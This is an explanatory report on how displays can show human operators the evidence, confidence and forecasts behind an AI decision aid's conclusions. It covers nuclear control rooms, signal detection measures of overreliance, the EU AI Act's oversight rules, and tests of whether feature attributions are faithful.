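# Showing operators the evidence and confidence behind an AI system's conclusions in real time

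## What an operator needs to see while an AI system is working

Software now helps to run power stations, ships and aircraft. It assesses the situation, recommends actions and sometimes carries them out. A human operator supervises both the process and the software and can intervene. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, covers how much of the software's working the operator should see and when. Researchers studied this question with autopilots and alarm panels long before machine learning, and much of the evidence on AI displays still comes from simulators of those older systems. The practical test of such a display is whether operators reject the system's wrong conclusions. A display can fail this test without anyone noticing, by making operators more likely to accept all of the system's conclusions, right or wrong.

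### A leak and a diagnosis

Researchers at a US government laboratory in Idaho have been developing a computerized operator support system, COSS, for nuclear control rooms. It monitors the plant, diagnoses faults and recommends a response. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe explain in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020) that it takes no operator actions itself, so the decision stays with the crew. In the demonstration scenario in *Human Factors and Technical Considerations for a Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, the water that carries heat away from the reactor core (the primary coolant) leaks outside the containment building. Unless the crew deals with the leak very quickly, they have to trip the reactor (shut it down at once).

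The case for such a system is that people are slow to notice small faults. According to *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants*, a minor leak in the cooling system may not be apparent until it reaches a critical threshold, though catching it earlier would usually leave ample time to correct it. The laboratory's test simulations covered the leak and a failed seal on a reactor coolant pump, and operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona tried the prototype in real time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) identifies the main remaining hurdle as convincing regulators that the system will not distract operators.

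Suppose the prototype showed one line of text, "coolant leak outside containment, isolate the line", instead of its series of screens. The operator could comply or not, but she would have very little basis for deciding. She could not tell whether the diagnosis was based on six instruments or on a single gauge that had drifted. A failed pump seal also loses coolant, and nothing on the screen would show whether the system had ruled that out. She would not know how the readings should change over the next two minutes if the diagnosis were right, so she could not notice if they didn't. A diagnosis with a probability of 95% would look the same as one with a probability of 55%. She could work all this out from the raw readings on the control boards, but COSS was meant to do that job for her, and the leak leaves little time for it.

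### Situation awareness

The operator in that case lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model, which most of the field uses, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. In the leak, perception is seeing that a tank level is falling, understanding is recognising that coolant is escaping outside containment, and projection is knowing roughly how long remains before the reactor has to trip.

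Situation awareness is hard to maintain in a nuclear plant, where operators watch hundreds of interacting parameters while reading alarms and following procedures. Lapses often show up as a late diagnosis, the wrong choice of procedure or poor coordination within the crew, according to *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026).

An operator working with an AI system has to keep track of the plant and also of what the software is doing, how it interprets the readings, and what it will conclude or do next. She can lose track of either one while following the other. For example, she may understand the plant well but not know that the software has lost one of its inputs, or she may follow the software closely and stop looking at the plant.

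Critics fairly object that people use the concept of situation awareness circularly. Investigators who infer lost awareness from a wrong action, and then use lost awareness to explain that action, have explained nothing. Experimenters can avoid this by measuring awareness separately from performance, for instance by freezing a simulation and asking the operator what the tank level is, what it means and where it will be in five minutes. A separate measure is useful because it can show good awareness alongside poor performance, or the reverse.

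### During the event or after it

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides the logic, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. The two differ more in timing and purpose than in content. For example, "Coolant is disappearing faster than the known outflows can account for" is display transparency if it is on the screen while the system is forming its diagnosis, and an explanation if the operator reads it in the debriefing. The report also allows for a case in between, where someone reads the explanation of a recommended action before deciding on it.

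The distinction matters most when time is short. The committee states, as its opinion, that in fast-moving work the current decision depends on the display, while explanations mostly help with later decisions by improving the operator's mental model, the working picture of how the system tends to behave. People under high workload cannot take in an extensive explanation. When they have more time, both the display and explanations can inform the decision directly.

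Long explanations have a mixed record even when there is no time pressure. MYCIN, an early expert system, explained its conclusions by tracing the chain of rules it had applied. This helped people's trust and insight, but Chakraborti and colleagues, whom the committee cites, call the extreme form of such output a soliloquy, in which the system gives its entire thought process to someone who wanted one piece of it. The National Academies also point to studies in which explanations raised trust even though they contained no meaningful new information. This is more worrying for an operator because it invites overreliance, which is accepting the system's conclusion when it is wrong.

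Miller (2021), as the committee reports, questions the emphasis on real time, arguing that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it works. They would have to understand it beforehand, through training and briefings, or afterwards, through reviews. The usual reply is that a system that learns also changes, so what operators learned in training goes out of date. The committee left the question open and asked for research on it by type of operation. For the leak, it seems right to combine the two approaches. Training can teach an operator that the diagnosis tends to go wrong when a particular sensor drifts, and real-time information can show her when that sensor is drifting.

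### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, which Skraaning and colleagues call seeing-into and seeing-through. In human factors, a transparent system is one whose goals, activities and inner workings the operator can observe (seeing-into). In teleoperation and network design, it is one so well made that the user does not notice it (seeing-through), so someone steering a remote arm feels as if they are handling the object directly. Display transparency is transparency in the seeing-into sense, for which Skraaning and colleagues would prefer the older word "apparency".

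Their main example of the other approach is the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff and risk a stall. Boeing added software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. MCAS ran silently during manual flight, and Boeing left it out of both the transition training and the crew operations manual. On Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, malfunctioning sensors fed MCAS a false angle, and it forced the nose towards the ground. The pilots then had to intervene by trimming the stabilizer by hand. But the designers had wrongly assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a person to step in, and they had given the pilots no way to tell what it was doing or even that it was active.

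Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can work unseen. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a loss of traction silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and a driver who is skidding has no use for a status display. They also expect that exposing everything about an advanced system would overload its operators. They leave the question of which kinds of automation call for which approach to future research. However, a person who has to take over from a system needs to see how it is working. Drivers are not expected to take over from stability control, but in the paper's other example, pilots had to step in when MCAS failed, regardless of what its designers had presumed.

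A full functional understanding of the opaque models that now do best at many tasks is probably beyond anyone in a control room. Skraaning and colleagues propose a more modest aim, "attainable comprehension", in which operators get a simplified rationale for what an otherwise opaque system decided. This is realistic, but unlike a fully visible mechanism, a simplified rationale can be easy to follow and still misdescribe what the system did.

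### Monitoring as signal detection

Even when the information is on the screen, the operator has to notice that something is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues of risk or faulty behaviour and accumulates evidence until there is enough to warrant stepping in.

Their framework distinguishes the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor, assess risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the effects. A radiologist who corrects one AI-generated report oversees the system in real time, while a developer who watches for drift across many scans, or a compliance officer who can demand retraining, oversees it over weeks. One person can hold several roles. The COSS operator, for example, both uses the diagnosis and checks it.

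On this account, monitoring requires that cues be available in time and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. Each of these can fail in a different way. If the warning that a sensor is unreliable sits two menus down, it is effectively unavailable. If it sits on the main screen among forty others, the operator may miss it, or see it and mistake it for routine noise. Putting more information on the main screen solves only the problem of buried warnings, and it makes the crowding worse.

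To intervene, an operator also needs, among other things, authority, skill and a remedy that is feasible in the time left. Gaube and colleagues warn that without these conditions, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Their framework is a synthesis from a 2025 research seminar. They tried it as a template in four domains, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, and in a hiring case it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. This trial was useful, but it did not measure whether overseers catch more errors.

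### Measuring whether operators tell right from wrong

In the most demanding form of effective oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, people intervene on erroneous outputs and rely on sound ones. Measuring this requires both the rate at which people accept right advice (hits) and the rate at which they reject wrong advice (correct rejections). Rejecting right advice is a miss, and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, also called overreliance.

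Take 100 pieces of advice, 75 right and 25 wrong. The operator accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Her hit rate H is 60/75, or 0.80, and her false-alarm rate F is 10/25, or 0.40. Signal detection theory turns these into a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. This gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29. A d′ of zero would mean that she accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. The negative c is a lean towards agreeing. (Researchers who count the fault as the signal, as is natural for alarms, get the same d′ and the opposite sign for c.)

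The percentage of correct decisions is misleading on its own. The operator in the example decides correctly 75 times out of 100, but so would someone who accepted every conclusion without looking. The table compares her results with those from two hypothetical displays, one that mainly makes her more likely to accept the system's conclusions and one that helps her tell correct conclusions from incorrect ones.

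| Display | Right advice accepted (of 75) | Wrong advice rejected (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 15 | 75 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Persuasive | 68 | 10 | 78 | 1.07 | −0.79 |
| Discriminating | 60 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

The persuasive display raises the number of correct decisions from 75 to 78, which would look like an improvement in a study that reported only accuracy. But the operator also accepts 15 wrong conclusions instead of 10.

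A lean towards agreeing is not a fault in itself. If accepting wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the best setting for this operator is c = ln(k/3)/d′, where the 3 comes from the three-to-one odds that the advice is right. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is about −1.0, which is much further towards agreement than her current setting. At k = 3 the best c is zero, and above that she should lean towards refusing. Judging whether an operator agrees too readily therefore requires some view of how harmful each mistake would be, and in a control room both can be serious.

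The formulas assume that the operator's impressions of advice quality are normally distributed, with the same spread for right and wrong advice. Small samples are the bigger concern in practice. A rate of 0.40 from 25 wrong pieces of advice has a standard error of about 0.10, so for a single operator the difference between accepting 10 and accepting 15 of them could easily be chance. Systems that are usually right make few errors, so experiments need either staged errors or many participants.

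### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these systems must be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The article does not mention forecasts or stated confidence, and it seems to leave open how much of the duty a provider can meet through the display and how much through measures left to the deploying organisation.

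These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

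It is unclear whether a diagnostic aid like COSS would count as high-risk in a European power station. The new regulation narrows the definition of "safety component" and excludes systems that solely assist the user. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to guidelines still in draft, gives examples of both kinds of system. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, but software that warns a grid control centre of an impending outage so that the operator can switch loads is not.

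*Automation bias in the AI Act* describes the difficulty of enforcing the Act's duty concerning automation bias, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator who is aware that she agrees too readily can start agreeing less, which shifts c, but her d′ will not improve unless the screen shows her something that looks different when the system is wrong.

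## Showing the evidence behind a conclusion

An operator can sometimes tell that a system is wrong from the list of readings it relied on, because an important reading may be missing or a listed value may disagree with the gauge. But control-room software takes in hundreds of readings and an operator can check only a few, so the system has to show only the critical evidence, meaning the observations that would change the conclusion or the right action if they were absent or different.

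### From many inputs to a short list

The system first flags readings that differ from its predictions. It then calculates how strongly each reading supports one possible explanation over another and ranks the readings by that amount. It displays the top few, each with its value and the conclusion it supports. The number to show depends on how much the operator can absorb.

Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) describe large-scale flagging in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*. Their group at Carnegie Mellon University monitors up to 5 million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Fixed thresholds produced tens of thousands of alerts daily, so reviewers abandoned them and inspected the data manually, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. The new system ranks data points by how far they deviate from expectation, and reviewers work down the list.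 In a three-month evaluation, this made reviewers 54 times faster, though they had largely been searching by hand under the old system.

A surprising reading does not by itself favor any particular explanation. A sharp rise in hospital admissions may reflect an outbreak or a change in how hospitals record admissions. If both explanations predict the rise equally well, it gives no reason to prefer either.

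### Likelihood ratios and the weight of evidence

Suppose the pressure in an engine is falling, and the cause is either a leak or a faulty sensor. Sensor faults have been four times as common as leaks, so the prior odds of a leak are 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of seeing it if there is a leak, divided by the probability of seeing it if the sensor is faulty. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this ratio. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, define it for a hypothesis h and an observation x as

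woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights can go on the screen as bars that add up:

log (posterior odds) = log (prior odds) + sum of the weights

In the engine, falling pressure has a likelihood ratio of 8, steady temperature 0.5 and slightly high flow 1.5. The odds of a leak become 1/4 × 8 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of weight doubles the odds. The operator would see something like this, with each block standing for about half a unit:

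| | Odds or ratio | Weight | Towards faulty sensor | Towards leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.25 | −2.0 | ████ | |
| Pressure falling | 8 | +3.0 | | ██████ |
| Temperature steady | 0.5 | −1.0 | ██ | |
| Flow slightly high | 1.5 | +0.6 | | █ |
| Result: leak, 60% | 1.5 | +0.6 | | █ |

The bars show that the diagnosis is what remains after two large amounts nearly cancel. The starting odds need their own bar. The three readings alone multiply to odds of 6 to 1, so without that bar, an operator who adds up the others will think a leak is about 86% likely.

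The multiplication is valid only if the readings are independent given the cause, meaning that once the cause is known, one reading provides no further information about another. Suppose the software also takes in a second pressure value, which comes from the same sensor by another route. If it counts the ratio of 8 twice, the odds rise to 12 and the probability of a leak to 92%, even though the second value adds no information. The correct ratio for the second value is its probability given the first value and a leak, divided by its probability given the first value and a sensor fault. This ratio is 1 for an exact copy, so the odds stay the same.

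When readings overlap only partly, the total is still well defined, but the individual bars are not, because whichever reading the software counts first gets the larger bar. With three or more possible faults, simple addition is also only approximate. "Not a leak" is then a mixture of faults, and readings that are independent under each separate fault are generally not independent under the mixture.

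Le and colleagues tested their display on house prices, using a classifier that assumes its features are independent. Two of the features, a house's age and the quality of its construction, are surely related. However, their method also works with other probabilistic classifiers.

### Feature attribution

A neural network usually has no explicit likelihoods to show operators. Feature attribution scores each input's share in the output, most often using Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. *Which Site, and When* (2026), a study of Himalayan floods and landslides, explains that the original problem was to divide a payout among players who had contributed unequally. With a model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the payout. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the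 inputs one at a time.

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and |S| is the group's size. In SHAP, the most widely used tool, v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest vary. The scores therefore add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders avoids having to choose which reading to count first, but related readings may share the credit, which can make each look less important than it is.

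*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how the average can mislead. Take a model with two on/off inputs, A and B. If A is on, the output is 1 whether B is on or off. If A is off, the output is 1.5 when B is on and −0.5 when B is off. Suppose both are on, so the output is 1.

The average output over the four combinations is 0.75. It is 1 with only A fixed and 1.25 with only B fixed. Adding A first therefore raises the average by 0.25, and adding it after B lowers it by 0.25, so A's SHAP score is zero. Adding B first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it after A changes nothing, so B scores 0.25. An operator would see no bar for A, which is enough to determine the output, and a clear bar for B, which cannot affect the output while A is on.

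An operator wants to know what the conclusion depends on, and reading that from the SHAP scores gives the wrong answer here. The arithmetic can still be defended as correct, because the scores measure how far each input moves the output from its average.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Létoffé and colleagues, who promote a rival tool called nuSHAP, compared its rankings with SHAP's. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the mean overlap was near zero for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, so their claim that the rankings have essentially no correlation is too strong for some of their own data. Disagreement between the tools also does not show which is right.

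### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows the operator which input would reverse the conclusion if it were different. Létoffé and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a set of inputs that can change the output while the other inputs stay fixed, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. In the two-input model, the only such set contains only A, the input with a SHAP score of zero.

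For the engine, the likelihood ratios give both the effect of removing each reading and the point at which a different reading would reverse the diagnosis:

| Reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a leak without it | Diagnosis reverses if its ratio falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falling | 8 | 16% | 5.33 |
| Temperature steady | 0.5 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Flow slightly high | 1.5 | 50% | 1.00 |

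Ranking the evidence by bar length would put the flow reading last, even though it is critical. Without it the two diagnoses are tied, and a flow reading that pointed even slightly towards a sensor fault would reverse the conclusion. The operator can also see from the counterfactual that the flow meter is worth checking.

Each of the three ratios could fall by a third before the diagnosis changed, so it matters which readings could plausibly have differed that much. The physics of the plant limits which readings can occur together, so software that changes the flow but not the pressure may produce a combination that is impossible in a real engine.

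Some counterfactual tests add evidence instead of changing it. In *CDEG* (2026), a language model receives a patient's findings with one new item added, then picks the better supported of two diagnoses or answers that the evidence is inconclusive. The model is instructed not to assume that the new item supports either diagnosis. In a control room, operators could use the same kind of comparison to identify which missing measurement is worth taking.

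### One recommendation, or evidence for each hypothesis

A conventional decision aid gives one answer and the reasons for it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps filter out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the person wants to examine. It doesn't have to recommend anything. For the engine, a conventional screen might show "leak: pressure falling, flow high". An evaluative screen would also show the steady temperature and give equal space to the case for a faulty sensor. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind for skin cancer, which shows evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

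Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 online participants, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each participant saw 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. The first group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and the third saw the evidence for all three price bands without a recommendation. The values in the d′ and c columns come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the group averages.

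| Display | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Evidence only, recommendation hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence for every price band | 76% | 53% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Hiding the recommendation made people agree with the model less, but they rejected right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. Showing evidence for every band reduced overreliance by about the same amount, took no longer, and preserved most of the agreement with right answers. It therefore seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more cautious. The d′ values are rough because they come from averages and the task had three options instead of two. Even with the best display, people agreed with more than half of the model's errors.

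A later experiment did not reproduce the gain. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. He graded their estimates by Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who could click to see the evidence for and against averaged 0.230, compared with 0.200 for those with no AI and 0.173 for those with only a recommendation, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

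Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round, which may explain part of the result. However, another group always saw the evidence and also showed no improvement beyond what chance could explain. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of the individuals' characteristics on average, while those in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. The evidence panel may have led them to look less at the facts of the case, which is a serious drawback if their job is to catch the panel's mistakes.

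Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection directly in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the displays, but recommendations made people more willing to say that the theme was present. Compared with no AI, the decision criterion (c) shifted by −0.19 with a bare recommendation and by −0.34 with a recommendation that included an explanation and uncertainty cues. When people could explore the evidence without a recommendation, c stayed about the same as without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw a bare recommendation.

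Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. Their c measures a lean towards finding a theme, not towards agreeing with the AI. Participants without AI were very reluctant to find one (c was about 1.16), so a move towards the middle could be an improvement, depending on how serious each kind of mistake is. More important for operators, an explanation attached to a recommendation had no detectable effect on discrimination but came with the largest change in willingness to say a theme was present.

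The case for showing evidence on each hypothesis is reasonable but far from settled. All three experiments used members of the public who faced no emergency. An operator with 30 seconds to isolate a leak may also need the recommendation, and the display could show the evidence against it alongside, without requiring a click.

### Comparing an alert with past alerts

Analysts in security operations centres, who decide whether alerts about network traffic indicate real attacks, also face too many inputs. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBuddy*, an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which information to check for a given alert, such as packet counts or traffic contents. They had no recordings of real analysts, so they trained software agents to investigate alerts and trained ContextBuddy to imitate the agents' choices. When the agents then worked with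 ContextBuddy on new alerts, their F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, rose by 2.5% on one public dataset and 9% on another. In about 15 cases, an agent abandoned a correct answer after taking ContextBuddy's suggestion.

Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never worked with intrusion detection, then used the system. The screen showed SHAP evidence for and against each type of event without recommending one. It also showed the mean, median and mode of each of the alert's features in past data, so users could see that a value was unusual without relying on the model's interpretation. Each person classified four alerts under each condition.

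| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Selection, with the option to see all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |

The statistics from past alerts and the SHAP evidence were also available with the full set of features, so the improvement came from the shorter list. Correct answers rose from 34 out of 52 to 45. Seven of the eleven extra correct answers came from one type of alert, harmless traffic that the model tended to mistake for an attack. Nobody classified it correctly with all the features on screen, but seven of the thirteen people did with the selection. This result is encouraging because it concerns the model's own errors, but it depends on one alert per person in each condition.

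The gain disappeared when people could switch between the selection and the full set. The two views sometimes suggested different answers, and participants had no good way to choose between them. Participants always did this condition last, so fatigue may have contributed. Experienced analysts might also have made better use of the extra features.

### How a display exposes an error

An operator catches an error when the screen conflicts with something she already knows. In the coolant leak at the power station, she expects a tank level to fall. If the evidence list shows pressure and temperature but not the tank level, she has a reason to doubt the diagnosis, provided she can tell why the level is missing. The software may lack the reading, may have checked it and found it uninformative, or may have found it relevant but left it off a short list. The display should distinguish these cases,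 because only in the first did the software make the diagnosis without considering the tank level.

In the house-price study by Le and colleagues, one participant who saw a recommendation pointed out that "the house is very old which is overlooked by the model". The participant could catch this because the screen showed the house's age along with the model's evidence.

Operators can catch a misread input more easily if the display shows the value the system used next to the raw reading. If the display says "temperature steady" beside a gauge that has climbed ten degrees, the operator can see the error. A bar that shows only how much temperature influenced the conclusion would hide it. The display may also show a large bar for an input that should have had no influence. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, which a clinician would know to disregard.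 *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers of signals over time, puts patient details such as age and sex on the same scale as the signal, so a reader can see when a classification depends mostly on those details.

None of this helps when the evidence convincingly supports the wrong conclusion. For one house in Le and colleagues' study, every item of evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Nothing in the display suggested an error, and the participants had no independent knowledge that would have made them suspicious. An experienced operator would know more, but could still catch only the errors that contradict what she knows.

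### Whether the displayed reasons are the real ones

All these checks assume that the displayed reasons are faithful, meaning that they are the ones that produced the conclusion. If a network diagnosed the leak from a quirk of one sensor but the screen shows falling pressure as the reason, the operator will check the pressure, find it falling, and accept the diagnosis more confidently. A conclusion with faithful reasons can still be wrong, but the operator then has a chance to see why.

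The engine's bars are faithful because the system reaches its conclusion by adding them up. A SHAP chart is a separate calculation about a model that works in some other way, so someone has to test whether the chart is faithful. Asking people whether they find it convincing doesn't test that. The written reasoning of language models raises the same problem in a different form.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the usual test of whether the scores are faithful. The tester ranks the inputs by score, deletes them one at a time starting with the highest, and reruns the model after each deletion to plot how the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, and faster than when the inputs are deleted in random order. The insertion test starts with an empty input and adds the highest-ranked inputs first, which should make the prediction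 rise quickly. A large part of the appeal of both tests is that nobody has to know the true reasons for the prediction in advance.

It is hard to define "removing" an input, because a model that takes a pressure reading must still receive some number. Zero is itself an alarming reading, the long-run average may be impossible given the other readings, and random noise is unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

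Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that the ranking under the deletion test depended heavily on the value used to replace deleted pixels. They proved that this happens even for a simple linear model, where one set of methods is optimal if the replacement is zero and a different set is optimal if it is uniform noise. Rankings under the insertion test were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far from normal. None of the replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic, though they propose a new one that does better at both.

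This makes some results hard to interpret. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), SHAP's average insertion score was lower than a random baseline's. But the test filled in missing features with random numbers, and the paper proposes a competing method.

Researchers increasingly test explanations with more than one replacement for the data they remove. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two, and also measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class, a counterfactual test. *GRAIL* compares a neutral filler with regenerated, realistic data, partly because an attribution method can do well just by using the same filler as the test. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a suspicious stretch of machine sound with the model's reconstruction of it and checks whether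 the anomaly score changes.

Another approach is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features. *Which Site, and When* does this and rejects the attribution if the new model predicts as well as the old one. This avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs, but it can reject a faithful attribution. For example, the original model may have depended on one pressure sensor, and the retrained model may do equally well using a neighbouring sensor.

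A model can also pass a removal test for the wrong reason. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised image explanations for the insertion score and then examined the network's internal computation. The selected pixels can produce a high-confidence output through different internal computation from that used for the complete image. In that case, the listed inputs are enough to produce the conclusion but are not the reason the model reached it.

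Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of inputs that differed by one known edit, and checked whether SHAP could identify the internal model features that the edit affected. The score is the chance that an affected feature ranks above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing. SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something and only 0.520 when it removed something. The test was imperfect, because the model's output moved in the expected direction in just 70% to 77% of cases. But if the pattern holds for plant data, an attribution chart would be least reliable at showing that something is missing.

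Attribution methods also have trouble with sensor readings over time, because the readings depend strongly on one another and on their own past. Suppose a leak lowers the pressure and the low pressure makes a pump speed up. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proves that standard methods, including SHAP, mix direct influences with ones that pass through another variable, so they may credit the pump with the pressure's influence. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) likewise finds that methods that assume independence are unreliable for tracing a fault to its cause in complex monitoring systems. An operator who assumes that the longest bar on an attribution chart marks the cause could end up repairing the pump instead of the leak.

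In a plant simulator, engineers can test the evidence the system shows against a known answer, which image researchers cannot do. They can make one sensor drift, wait until the system's diagnosis changes, and check whether that sensor appears on the operator's list. They would have to repeat this for many faults and combinations of faults, and the results would cover only the faults they had thought to simulate.

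## Showing predictions and critical transitions

An operator can check a list of evidence only against what she already knows. If the display also predicts what should happen next, she can check the system's conclusions against what the plant does. The message "coolant leak outside containment" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, but if the display adds that the tank level will fall below 50% within five minutes, she can watch whether it does. Forecasts are therefore useful even when the system's reasoning is too complicated to follow, or when the reasons it displays are not the ones it actually used.

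### What a forecast can test

A correct forecast supports a diagnosis only if the forecast outcome was less likely under the rival diagnosis. In the engine example, the evidence indicated a 60% probability of a leak, and the alternative was a faulty sensor. Suppose the system forecasts that the pressure reading will fall by another 4 to 6 units in the next two minutes. Given the readings so far, the chance of this is 90% if there is a leak and 30% if the sensor is faulty. A fall within that range triples the odds of a leak, raising its probability to 82%, while any other result lowers it to 18%.

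A vaguer forecast comes true more often but is weaker evidence for the diagnosis. If the range is so wide that the reading will land in it 99% of the time with a leak and 80% of the time with a faulty sensor, a correct forecast raises the probability of a leak only from 60% to 65%. An operator who watches a series of such forecasts come true may start to trust the system for predicting readings that were likely under either explanation. It is better to display predictions that differ between the possible explanations. For the engine, a good choice would be the reading on a second pressure gauge, which a leak would lower but a fault in the first sensor would not.

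The operator may have to isolate the coolant leak before the five minutes are up, and once she does, the original forecast no longer applies. If the tank level then stays above 50%, she can't tell whether her action worked or the forecast was wrong. The display can also show a forecast for the action, such as "with the line isolated, the level should steady within one minute". If the level keeps falling, she knows that the leak is somewhere else or that the valve has not closed.

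### Trajectories, time limits, plans and expected readings

A projected trajectory extends the line of past readings, usually with a band to show the uncertainty. The band should widen with time. If a reading changes by an independent random amount each minute, the band's width grows with the square root of the time, so it is four times as wide after 16 minutes as after one. Even when the system is right, one reading in ten will fall outside a 90% band, so a single miss is only weak evidence that the system is wrong. A run of misses is stronger evidence, but neighbouring readings tend to share the same error, so five misses in a row are weaker evidence than five independent ones.

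Operators often care more about when a value will reach a limit than about its whole trajectory. Suppose a tank is 60% full, is losing 2 percentage points a minute, and must not fall below 20%. The operator has 20 minutes. If the rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.5 points a minute, she has between 16 and 25 minutes, and if isolating the leak takes six minutes, she has to decide within ten to be safe. A display that shows only "20 minutes to limit" would leave her to work out the range and the deadline under pressure.

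When the system can act for itself, the operator also needs to see its planned actions and what will trigger them. If the display shows "Close the valve when the level falls below 50%", she can watch the level drop and object before the valve closes. The plan should also include the result that would count as success, so she can tell whether closing the valve worked.

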